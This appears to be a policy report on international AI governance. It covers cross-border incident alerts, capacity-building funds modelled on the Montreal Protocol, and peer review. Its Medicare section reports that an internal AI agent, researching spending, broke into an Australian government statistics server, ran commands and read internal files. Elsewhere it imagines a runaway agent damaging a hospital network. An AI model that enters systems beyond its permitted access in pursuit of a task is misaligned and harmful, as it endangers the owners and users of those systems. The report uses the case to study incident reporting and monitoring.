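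Earlier experience suggests that the duty to answer matters most in an alert channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined even though the two militaries had a working telephone link.

Even a loosely defined channel could prevent a serious mistake. If an American company's runaway AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might mistake the damage for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could help. It would help more if the two governments had agreed beforehand what evidence to send with it, since a government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident.

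### Disease outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations contain all seven parts in some form. A national authority has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. The state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. Each state also keeps a focal point that the WHO can reach at any hour.

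The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours, whereas the OECD's monitor has no power to require a reply.

It is hard to say how often states meet the 24-hour deadline, because it runs from when they finish their own assessment. Cases vary widely. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, 15 days after doctors took the earliest known sample. The WHO learned of the original outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a city website, rather than from a notification. It asked China for verification on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow.

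Detecting a health event often takes longer than reporting it. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, about three months after the first case, mainly because nobody had recognised the disease. Bochner and colleagues (2023) examined 41 health events in five countries and found that 71% were reported to the responsible health authority within a day of detection, but only 54% were detected within a week of starting. The study measured reporting inside countries, so it is only indirect evidence about the WHO's deadline.

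Reporting promptly also hurt South Africa. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, although under the regulations states should avoid unnecessary interference with traffic. This gave governments a reason to report new variants more slowly. The regulations formally protect states that report, but the WHO cannot penalise countries that punish them for it.

The recent amendments did not fix this. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority to oversee implementation, but kept the 24-hour deadline. In 2022 the United States proposed that the WHO share what it knows with other countries if a government does not accept its help within 48 hours, but governments left this out of the amendments. The United States and Italy rejected the final package, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026.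 Governments did not tighten deadlines after a pandemic that killed millions, so they are unlikely to accept strict ones for AI because of a few break-ins.

### Nuclear accidents and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force a month later, about six months after the accident.

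Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must notify others "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident releases or may release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later send any other information that would help them protect themselves. The convention sets no deadline in hours.

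States have rarely, if ever, used the formal notification procedure in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the most serious since Chernobyl, Japanese officials contacted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within hours, but mostly through its ordinary emergency arrangements. Accidents on that scale are very rare, so such limited use isn't evidence that the procedure has failed. The convention's network of national contact points is also useful between accidents, because the IAEA regularly tests it in exercises.

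A more troubling case came in 2017, when stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a reprocessing plant. Russia denied responsibility, and no state reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

Other countries can detect a nuclear accident by measuring its fallout. An AI agent that breaks into a server leaves no such trace, and the best evidence is often in the developer's logs. Governments would therefore depend on AI developers to report incidents even more than they depend on nuclear states to report accidents.

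### The Medicare breach

The agent that entered the Australian portal was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency. It then turned to a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got the server to run its commands. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

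Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table below adds the dates when the two American deadlines would have expired if they had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
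| 15 August | New York's 72 hours would have run out | 57 |
| 27 August | California's 15 days would have run out | 69 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

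OpenAI missed New York's deadline by 26 days and California's by 14. But the longest delay, 54 days, came before either reporting period would have started. OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, but faster reporting would not have.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Officials then took another week to inform the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of the delay. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were not designed for an incident of this kind. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do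 better for Australia* (2026).

Neither California's nor New York's law would have helped. New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident in either state. An earlier version of New York's act might have covered it, because its examples of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. The 2026 amendments brought the act closer to California's narrower wording. Even if OpenAI had filed on time, the report would have gone to an American state office with no duty to tell the Australian government.

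An international rule would therefore have had to add several things:

- a trigger that covers unauthorised entry into someone else's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt and even if the model is still in testing
- a duty to tell the affected country directly, as in the nuclear convention
- a contact point in every country that answers at any hour, as in the health regulations
- a duty to monitor agents while they run, so that a developer cannot gain time by not looking
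- a way to warn other countries that use the same software, without publishing the flaw before they can fix it

The contact points would be inexpensive and need no treaty. A forum such as the network of AI safety institutes could draw up a list in weeks, and developers could start using it at once. The monitoring duty is much harder to put in place, because someone outside the company would have to check that it was doing the monitoring.

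Australia may not wait for an international rule. A review asked the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, although the headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents the plan as settled. Ministers have accepted the recommendation but have not yet created a duty or set a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. A national law could work reasonably well for a country where OpenAI has customers and wants to expand. A small state with few paying users would have much less leverage, and it may not have a security team to read emailed alerts.

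## Capacity-building programmes

A country can act on an incident alert, a test result or a technical standard only if somebody there has the necessary skills, authority and equipment. Governments set up capacity programmes to supply what is missing, but most of the sums they announce are targets or promises, not money received.

### Four kinds of help

Governments use "capacity-building" for four activities that need different things and fail for different reasons.

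| Activity | What goes in | What comes out | A useful measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people | Teachers, course places, officials' time | People who have finished a course | Share who use the new skill at work a year later |
| Building regulators | Salaries, legal drafting, testing equipment | An authority with staff and powers | Cases it handles, and whether its staff stay after the donor leaves |
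| Access to computing power and data | Chips or cloud credits, electricity, datasets | Computing hours and datasets on offer | Hours the intended users actually use, and what they build |
| Paying for participation | Travel, translation, staff to prepare positions | Delegates in the room | Proposals they submit, and how many change the text |

Donors tend to report outputs, such as the number of people trained, because these are the easiest to count. Suppose a donor accurately reports that it spent $500,000 to train 100 officials, or $5,000 each. A year later, 60 still work for their governments and 20 of those test or regulate AI systems, so the cost per official who uses the training is $25,000. If five of the 20 would have learned the same things anyway, the course made the difference for only 15, at about $33,000 each.

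When a course has more qualified applicants than places, the organisers can get a much better estimate of its effect by drawing lots for the places and, a year later, comparing the applicants who got in with those who didn't.

Regulators are harder to evaluate because a government can create one on paper. The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call reforms that copy the look of a working institution without its function "isomorphic mimicry". An AI authority with a law, a director and a website, but no staff who can test a model, would be an example. A government can use UNESCO's readiness assessments to find out what it lacks, but the money to fill those gaps has to come from elsewhere.

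### Demand and unequal computing power

Tanner and colleagues report that only governments put capacity-building first in the UN consultations, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking is only a rough guide to opinion, because the submissions came from people and organisations that chose to write in. It also makes the two goals look more opposed than they are. A safety rule does little in a country whose officials cannot check whether developers follow it, so training those officials would serve both goals.

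Developing countries have some reason to feel that the existing forums neglect them. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen bodies and texts from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasise closing the global AI divide. Of the eight they class as Western or like-minded, six scored 0 and none scored 2. The UN, UNESCO and African Union texts all scored 2. These scores measure what founding documents emphasise, not how much help the bodies have provided.

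The gap is widest in computing power. According to the UN panel, the United States and China together have about 90% of the capacity in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Most of the remaining 10% is in Europe, the Gulf and the richer parts of Asia, so most of the other 191 UN members have less than the roughly 0.05% each would get from an equal split. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only about 30 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

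Counting machines by location overstates the gap in one respect, because a researcher in Nairobi can rent processors in Virginia. But the researcher must pay in dollars, and the foreign provider or its government can cut off the service. Chatham House adds that this dependence limits a country's influence over standards and infrastructure. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel attributes the divide to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, which requires talent and competent public services as well as chips.

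No aid programme could put most countries at the frontier of AI development. At 2026 prices, $50 million might buy about a thousand top-end processors with their servers and networking, while the leading developers train models on clusters hundreds of times that size. But a thousand processors are plenty for adapting an open model to a local language, running a hospital service or testing models before a ministry buys them. These goals are more sensible for a donor than trying to catch up, and they cost far less.

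Countries can also get more from a small budget by pooling machines, so that they stand idle less often. Chatham House recommends such "compute coalitions" and gives several examples that have already begun. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. An African "AI factory" initiative develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies, which removes the need for dollars.

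### Money pledged, committed and spent

A donor pledges money when it makes a public promise, commits it when it signs a contract or approves a budget for a particular purpose, and spends it when it pays. Donors often fail to commit or spend large sums that they have pledged. Several of the best-known AI capacity initiatives have not yet received any pledges.

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. China proposed it and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with training, technology and infrastructure, but does not require anyone to pay. A year later, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed the resolution in a statement published by gmt8press (2025). They also welcomed a friendship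 group of UN members that promotes AI capacity-building.

Two months after the resolution, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund for AI. Governments took up its ideas for a scientific panel and a dialogue, but not the fund. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked Secretary-General António Guterres only to suggest ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions. He reported back in 2025 and also favoured a fund. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion and pointed out that this was less than 1% of one large technology company's annual revenue.

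The $3 billion is a request and does not count as money pledged, committed or spent. In its July statement to the Geneva Dialogue, the South Centre (2026), a research body run by developing countries, was still calling for governments to back their commitments with financing and measurable progress. The panel and the dialogue could run on existing UN staff and small donations, but a fund needs substantial government money every year.

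The New Delhi summit produced a set of voluntary initiatives on access. The governments that endorsed its declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes wider access to computing power, data and models. They also noted or recognised several shared resources, including a collection of successful AI applications that other countries can copy, a library of safety tools and benchmarks, a network of scientific institutions and guidance on retraining workers. The declaration set no budget for any of these. A collection of case studies can save a ministry some time and costs little to maintain, but it does not provide computing hardware or pay staff.

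| Initiative | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | None | Appeal for help |
| UN global fund for AI | $3 billion | Target |
| New Delhi charter and shared resources, 2026 | None | Voluntary texts and platforms |
| Current AI, a public-interest partnership from the 2025 Paris summit | $400 million | Pledged at launch, towards a target of $2.5 billion |
| US funding after the June 2026 Pax Silica summit | Three projects of $1–50 million each | On offer to applicants |

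Larger figures usually refer to something other than capacity-building programmes. Microsoft announced in New Delhi that it was on course to invest $50 billion in developing countries by 2030. Much of that will pay for Microsoft's own data centres, whose services it sells. Such investment may well do more for access than any UN programme, but it goes where there are paying customers, so it will tend to miss the countries with the least capacity.

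India has funded AI capacity for its own users, not just pledged to. In 2024 its cabinet approved about $1.2 billion for a national AI programme, which has since offered researchers and start-ups tens of thousands of processors at under a dollar an hour. Governments are much slower to commit sums like that to users in other countries.

Even so, new bodies keep forming. Tanner and colleagues describe the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce in July 2026. It brings together about 44 heads of state, UN officials and executives, and prioritises helping the 2.2 billion people still offline, who would need an internet connection before any AI programme.

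### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In response to the demand for capacity-building, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later.

#### What the agreement provides

The agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation's principles include following the purposes of the UN Charter and extensive consultation among members, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization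 Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

The organisation plans to put capacity-building first. CCTV (2026), China's state broadcaster, reports that it will give priority to policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and support the UN's role in AI governance. The agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, decisions and membership. CCTV adds that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with others or unnecessarily constrain its AI development.

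#### Signatures and ratifications

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. Some sources give 38 signatories, which was also correct as of their dates. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the Asian signatories.

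Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more countries signing on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37. On 9 November China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai, so one more country presumably signed in between.

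Far fewer countries have gone on to approve the agreement. China was the first, when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). The RCC notice was premature in calling the signatories "member states" the day after the ceremony. In November the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, so there are no programmes to evaluate yet.

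#### Supporters and critics

*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), published in the Botswana government's Daily News, reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to "the call of the Global South". Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI is advancing quickly while its governance is fragmented and leaves developing countries badly under-represented. The complaint is fair. Guterres attended the signing, which gave the project some standing at the UN.

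Critics ask who will pay, who will decide and how an organisation open to every state could agree on effective rules. Guey and colleagues collected these questions in June 2026, before the signing. They describe the project as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution instead of working only within the old ones, and they think China is giving up agreement on values to gain a larger membership. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the doubts are not only Western. Tanner and colleagues likewise see an ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance.

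Whether the new organisation divides the world into blocs depends partly on whether members can take help from both China and the United States. Kazakhstan has already tried to do so, joining Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, in June and signing the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. This supports China's assurance that membership is not exclusive, but it is only one case, and neither side has yet asked Kazakhstan to choose.

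Platforms that match members with suppliers deserve more attention than they have had, because they will probably lead many members to China's downloadable models. A country that gets a free model and the engineers to install it is better off than before, but may find it expensive to switch later. Members could limit that risk by requiring open bidding and data formats that work with any supplier's system.

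### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The ozone treaty provides the strongest evidence that paying for capacity can change what countries do. The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires its parties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It gave developing countries with low use per person ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out anyway, because they expected demand for refrigerators to grow and did not want to pay for damage that rich countries had mostly caused.

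In 1990 governments agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund. They gave it $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

#### Who pays and who decides

About 50 richer countries contribute in proportion to their UN dues, which depend mainly on national income. They renegotiate the total every three years. For 2024 to 2026 the parties agreed a budget of $965 million, the largest so far. The Multilateral Fund has received about $5 billion over its lifetime. Donors have paid more than 90% of what they agreed to pay, so pledges to the Fund have been much more reliable than typical summit pledges.

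An Executive Committee of 14 governments, seven from developing countries and seven from other countries, approves the spending. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore decide funding or its conditions without support from the other group.

#### Agreed incremental costs

The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching away from a controlled chemical compared with continuing to use it. The Committee works from a list of eligible costs, so a factory owner cannot set the amount alone. Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year and a company from a rich country owns 20% of it. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the Fund's rules for such projects.

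| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment that works with the substitute | $600,000 |
| Trials and retraining | $50,000 |
| Higher running costs for a limited period | $100,000 |
| Savings on maintenance | −$50,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$700,000** |
| Deduction for 20% rich-country ownership | −$140,000 |
| **Grant** | **$560,000** |

The grant comes to $11.20 per kilogram of CFCs the factory stops using each year. In the 1990s the Committee set a ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram for household refrigerators, so this project would qualify. If the owner also wants to spend another $300,000 to double the factory's output, the Fund pays none of it, because the phase-out does not require a bigger factory.

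#### Payment for results

At first the Fund paid for projects one factory at a time. From the late 1990s it increasingly signed agreements with governments to phase out a chemical entirely or across a whole sector. The government accepts a yearly limit on consumption or production and receives the money in instalments. Before releasing an instalment, the Committee reviews the reported figures and, for the larger countries, an independent check of them. If a country has exceeded its limit, the Committee can withhold the instalment or cut the grant by a fixed sum for every kilogram of excess.

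In the best-known case, the Fund agreed in 1999 to give China $150 million over about a decade if it closed its CFC factories on schedule. China stopped nearly all production in 2007, more than two years ahead of the deadline.

The Fund also pays for a small ozone office in each of more than 140 developing countries, often for only tens of thousands of dollars a year. This may be its most cost-effective spending. The offices collect the data, run import licensing and deal with customs, so each country always has an official whose job depends on ozone work. The UN Environment Programme runs regional networks where the offices share experience.

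#### The record

Developing countries as a group ended nearly all use of CFCs by their 2010 deadline, although their consumption had still been growing in the early 1990s. Worldwide, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Almost every party reports its data each year, and most of those that missed a limit returned to compliance under an agreed plan.

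The worst known failure happened in China, which had received money from the Fund. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A second team traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, where illegal producers were probably supplying foam makers. Emissions fell quickly after the findings became public and Chinese authorities stepped up inspections. The episode shows the risk of paying for reported results, because the reports had shown no problem for years and only measurements of the air revealed it.

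The phase-out was also helped by substitutes that chemical companies had developed, which were often affordable, and by the protocol's restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. But the trade rules were already in the 1987 text, and China and India joined only after the London meeting had added funding. The Fund probably explains much of their participation and probably sped up the phase-out that followed. The protocol is also the clearest support for the view that states often fail to meet their obligations because they lack the means, not because they want to cheat.

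### Programmes that evaluators found weak

Training programmes have a much poorer record. In 2008 the World Bank's evaluation group examined the training that the Bank had financed in developing countries. Most participants had learned something, but the training improved their organisations' performance only about half the time. When it failed, the reason was usually that nobody had checked beforehand which skills the organisation lacked, that the course was too general, or that participants returned to offices without the budget, equipment or authority to apply what they had learned.

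A half-success rate may be better than many programmes without an evaluation achieve, but it means that a donor can learn very little from the number of people trained. The problem is probably worse for AI, because officials who learn to test models can often earn several times as much in a company, and a course on the models of 2026 will be partly out of date by 2028.

Participation funds show a similar pattern. From 2003 to 2015, a trust fund of the UN's food and health agencies paid for roughly 2,000 officials from developing countries to attend meetings of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards. Evaluators agreed that more countries took part as a result, but they found much less progress in what those countries contributed. Delegates who lacked laboratory data or a national committee at home had little to add to disputes over matters such as pesticide limits.

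The two agencies responded to the criticism with a successor fund, which began in 2016. It pays for several years of work on a country's own food-standards system, so that its delegates arrive with a position and some evidence. AI standards bodies could take this approach from the start. A travel grant to a meeting of the ISO/IEC committee on AI would achieve more if it came with the salary of an engineer who reads the drafts between meetings.

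These programmes paid for training and travel without making the money depend on results. This is their main difference from the Multilateral Fund for ozone protection, which paid for measurable changes and withheld a government's next instalment if those changes did not happen.

### What carries over from ozone to AI

Some AI programmes could easily adopt payment by instalments. Suppose a fund offers a small country $300,000 over three years for an office that receives AI incident alerts at any hour. The fund pays the first $100,000 when the government has named the office and hired the staff. It makes the second payment if the office answers at least nine out of ten unannounced test messages within an hour, and the third if the office also passes each message to the right agency the same day. An office would fail the test if nobody read its inbox for a day and a half, as happened in the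 Australian Medicare case.

The small national offices are also worth copying. An office with one or two permanent officials who know their counterparts abroad would cost little and could handle incident alerts, comments on draft standards and requests for computing time. A committee with equal seats for donors and recipients would address some of the critics' questions about the Shanghai organisation, and would work equally well for a UN fund.

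Incremental cost is harder to apply to AI. The ozone committee could subtract the cost of the old refrigerator from the cost of the new one because the protocol required a specific change. Most AI programmes have no such requirement to start from. Nobody can say what it costs a country to become "capable in AI", and the work has no end date, whereas a factory has to give up CFCs only once. The method works better where there is a specific duty. If governments agreed that every model in public use must pass a safety test in the local language, it would be easy to calculate the cost of translating the test and paying native speakers to check the results.

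Such duties are rare. Developing countries accepted binding limits under the Montreal Protocol, which acknowledges that their ability to meet those limits depends on the financial help. By contrast, the Shanghai organisation promises its members freedom from unnecessary constraints, and the proposed UN fund would rely on voluntary contributions. Neither sets obligations that a donor could hold a recipient to, or gives a recipient a claim on the donor if the money does not arrive.

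Some kinds of aid would also be harder to verify than others. Access to computing power is easier to verify than most, because a data centre operator can log every hour of computing that a university uses. A fund would need surprise exercises or outside inspectors to check a government's claim to have a working regulator, because there is no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 emissions.

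The largest difference lies in the donors' motives. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever someone releases it, so rich countries protected their own citizens by paying to convert a factory in India. They would benefit similarly from faster incident reports or better-secured servers abroad. A donor of computing power, however, may worry that it is equipping a commercial competitor or that someone will misuse the machines. Donors therefore have the strongest reasons to pay for reporting and security, while many recipients most want chips, data and skills.

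The Montreal bargain suggests a way to combine the two. A fund could offer cloud-computing credits each quarter to countries that keep a working incident office and share what they learn. Credits are easy to withhold, as are the benefits of trade agreements but not those of most other treaties. Recipients might object for that reason, since one reason they want capacity programmes is to stop depending on computing power that foreigners can switch off. Pooled regional data centres would meet the objection better, but a donor that has already paid for the building has much less to withhold.

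## State reporting and peer review

Unlike a fund, most forums have no payments to withhold when a government breaks a promise, so they ask governments to explain themselves. In self-reporting, a government describes its own record, usually by answering a questionnaire. In peer review, other governments read that account, ask questions and recommend changes. Neither carries a penalty, unlike reviews that can put a country on a public blacklist. AI has some self-reporting and a set of voluntary assessments, but no regular peer review.

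### One review, from questionnaire to follow-up

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery runs one of the most demanding peer reviews. It monitors a 1997 convention whose parties must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. When one party is reviewed, two others act as lead examiners and send experts, often prosecutors, who work with OECD staff.

The government first answers a long questionnaire about its laws, investigations and court cases. The examiners then visit for several days and meet judges, company lawyers, journalists and campaigners as well as officials. A ministry might truthfully write that it runs a specialised anti-bribery unit, and the examiners might learn only during the visit, from the unit's head, that it has two investigators and has not opened a case in three years.

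OECD staff and the examiners draft a report, and the government can correct errors and dispute the conclusions. The whole Group then discusses the draft in Paris and adopts it by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it. The OECD publishes the report. About two years later the government reports back in writing, and the Group publishes its view on whether each recommendation is fully, partially or not implemented. If little has changed, the Group can ask for extra reports, send a mission to meet ministers or issue a public warning.

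### UNESCO's reports on AI ethics

The closest equivalent in AI is UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In the adopting clause, UNESCO (2021) only recommends that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", so ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) overstates its force by describing it as committing all 194 member states to its principles. The Recommendation rejects social scoring and mass surveillance, but IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some states that adopted it were known to use AI for mass surveillance.

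Members report on what they have done, generally every four years. UNESCO's working document *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* describes them as "invited" to do so. UNESCO's constitution makes reporting on recommendations a duty, but a member that does not report faces no penalty.

Germany's answers, from February 2025, show what this kind of questionnaire can and can't reveal. The questions cover whether a country has a national AI strategy, a data protection law and remedies for people harmed by AI. Germany could say yes to almost everything, often by citing the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed seven months before UNESCO adopted its text. Most of the questions are about whether a measure exists, so an unenforced law gets the same "yes" as one that works. Germany acknowledged some gaps, such as the shortage of data for training AI in Sorbian and Frisian. But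 it also wrote that negotiations on an EU directive on AI liability were continuing, in the same month that the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. Another government reviewing the answers would probably have asked about that, but nobody had the job of checking them, as with the company reports under the Hiroshima framework.

Low participation is another weakness. According to Japan's National Diet Library, 77 countries contributed to the first round of reports on UNESCO's recommendation on open science, which was adopted at the same 2021 conference. That is about 40% of the membership. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026, after which it will owe no further reports.

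### Readiness assessments

UNESCO also offers countries a more detailed, voluntary assessment. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in December 2022, helps each country work out how prepared it is to use and govern AI ethically. Local experts usually do the work with a ministry and UNESCO staff. They gather data on law, society, the economy, science, education and technology, consult people outside government, and write a report with recommendations. Chile was the first country to finish. A consulting firm contracted by UNESCO carried out its assessment in less than a year.

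When UNESCO launched Chile's report, it said it was working with more than fifty countries, but that figure includes assessments still under way. Rich countries have less use for the method. Germany told UNESCO that it had not done an assessment and was not interested in one, although three of its ministries had commissioned the OECD to review the country's AI policy.

The published findings vary in how critical they are. Cambodia had no finalised national AI strategy and somewhat fragmented institutions, according to *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). GDN Online presented Bahrain's findings as praise for the country's "tangible progress", with a 100% score for technology adoption and infrastructure. India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, but the government's own AI programme was one of UNESCO's partners in writing it,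 according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). A government that helps write its own assessment is more likely to accept the advice but also has more chances to soften it.

Readers can't easily use the assessments to compare countries either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the method as a diagnosis of one country rather than a fixed scale for comparing policies.

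Some evidence suggests that governments use the results. Chile's assessment came with recommendations for updating the national AI policy, according to UNESCO, and in May 2024 the government published an updated policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. Laos announced that its first national strategy would draw on its assessment, which a minister called a "strategic compass" in AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. Both cases are signs of uptake but weak evidence of effectiveness, because a government that volunteers for an assessment usually plans to write a policy anyway. The assessment may have influenced the policy's content more than the decision to write one.

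UNESCO publishes the results in an online observatory to encourage what ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) calls "peer learning", but no other government questions the findings, so the process is not peer review. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has a similar voluntary scheme. It had completed 26 national assessments by July 2026 and had ten more under way, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

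The OECD has the most experience of peer review in other fields, but it has not yet set up regular reviews of AI policy in which members question one another. Kooperation International's *OECD-Bericht* (2025) reports that the OECD relied on a survey and interviews with policymakers to review EU members' AI strategies. The OECD's AI policy site also has an index of countries' progress on its AI recommendation. An index is cheaper than a visit and covers more countries, but a government can ignore it more easily than a question another government asks in person.

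### Foreign bribery: strict reviews, uneven enforcement

The OECD Working Group on Bribery has reviewed its members in phases since 1999. It first checked whether their laws matched the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, then how they applied those laws, and later concentrated on enforcement. Nearly every party now has a foreign bribery law.

Enforcement is much patchier. By the end of 2021, after two decades of reviews, only about 25 of the 44 parties had punished anyone for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. Together they had sanctioned nearly 700 people and more than 250 companies, with the United States well ahead of the rest. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. In February 2025 President Trump paused American enforcement, and the Justice Department resumed it that June under narrower guidelines.

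Britain is the best-known case of the Group's pressure apparently working. Examiners had been calling for a modern bribery law for years. In December 2006, British prosecutors dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and the Group ordered an extra review. In 2008 it publicly criticised Britain's failure to change the law and warned that foreign business partners and development banks might start checking British companies more closely. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. British lawyers and campaigners had also wanted a new law, so the Group was not solely responsible, but its repeated criticism made further delay embarrassing and possibly expensive.

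*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky, 2018) gives better evidence of an effect on behaviour, using surveys of companies in Vietnam. Managers reported only how many activities on a list applied to their firm, so none had to admit to bribery, which was on only some of the lists. If the average count is 2.0 without the bribery item and 2.2 with it, about 20% of firms paid bribes. After the Group began its tougher third phase of reviews, bribery fell among firms from countries in the convention compared with firms from other countries.

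Part of that gap may have come from firms based in countries outside the convention. In later work with two colleagues, Jensen and Malesky found signs that these firms had started to bribe more, perhaps because their competitors had stopped. China is outside the convention. If a group of countries reviewed one another's supervision of AI developers but left out a major AI power, stricter supervision inside the group could give developers outside it a similar opening.

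### Human rights: nearly everyone takes part

The UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review examines each of the 193 UN members about every four and a half years. The government under review submits a report, and the UN's human rights office adds two summaries, one of findings by UN bodies and one of submissions from civil society. Any UN member can then speak and make recommendations in a three-and-a-half-hour session in Geneva. The government later announces which recommendations it accepts and which it merely "notes".

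Every UN member took part in each of the first three rounds, although Israel attended one review nine months late, in 2013. Full participation ended in November 2025, when the United States did not appear for its review.

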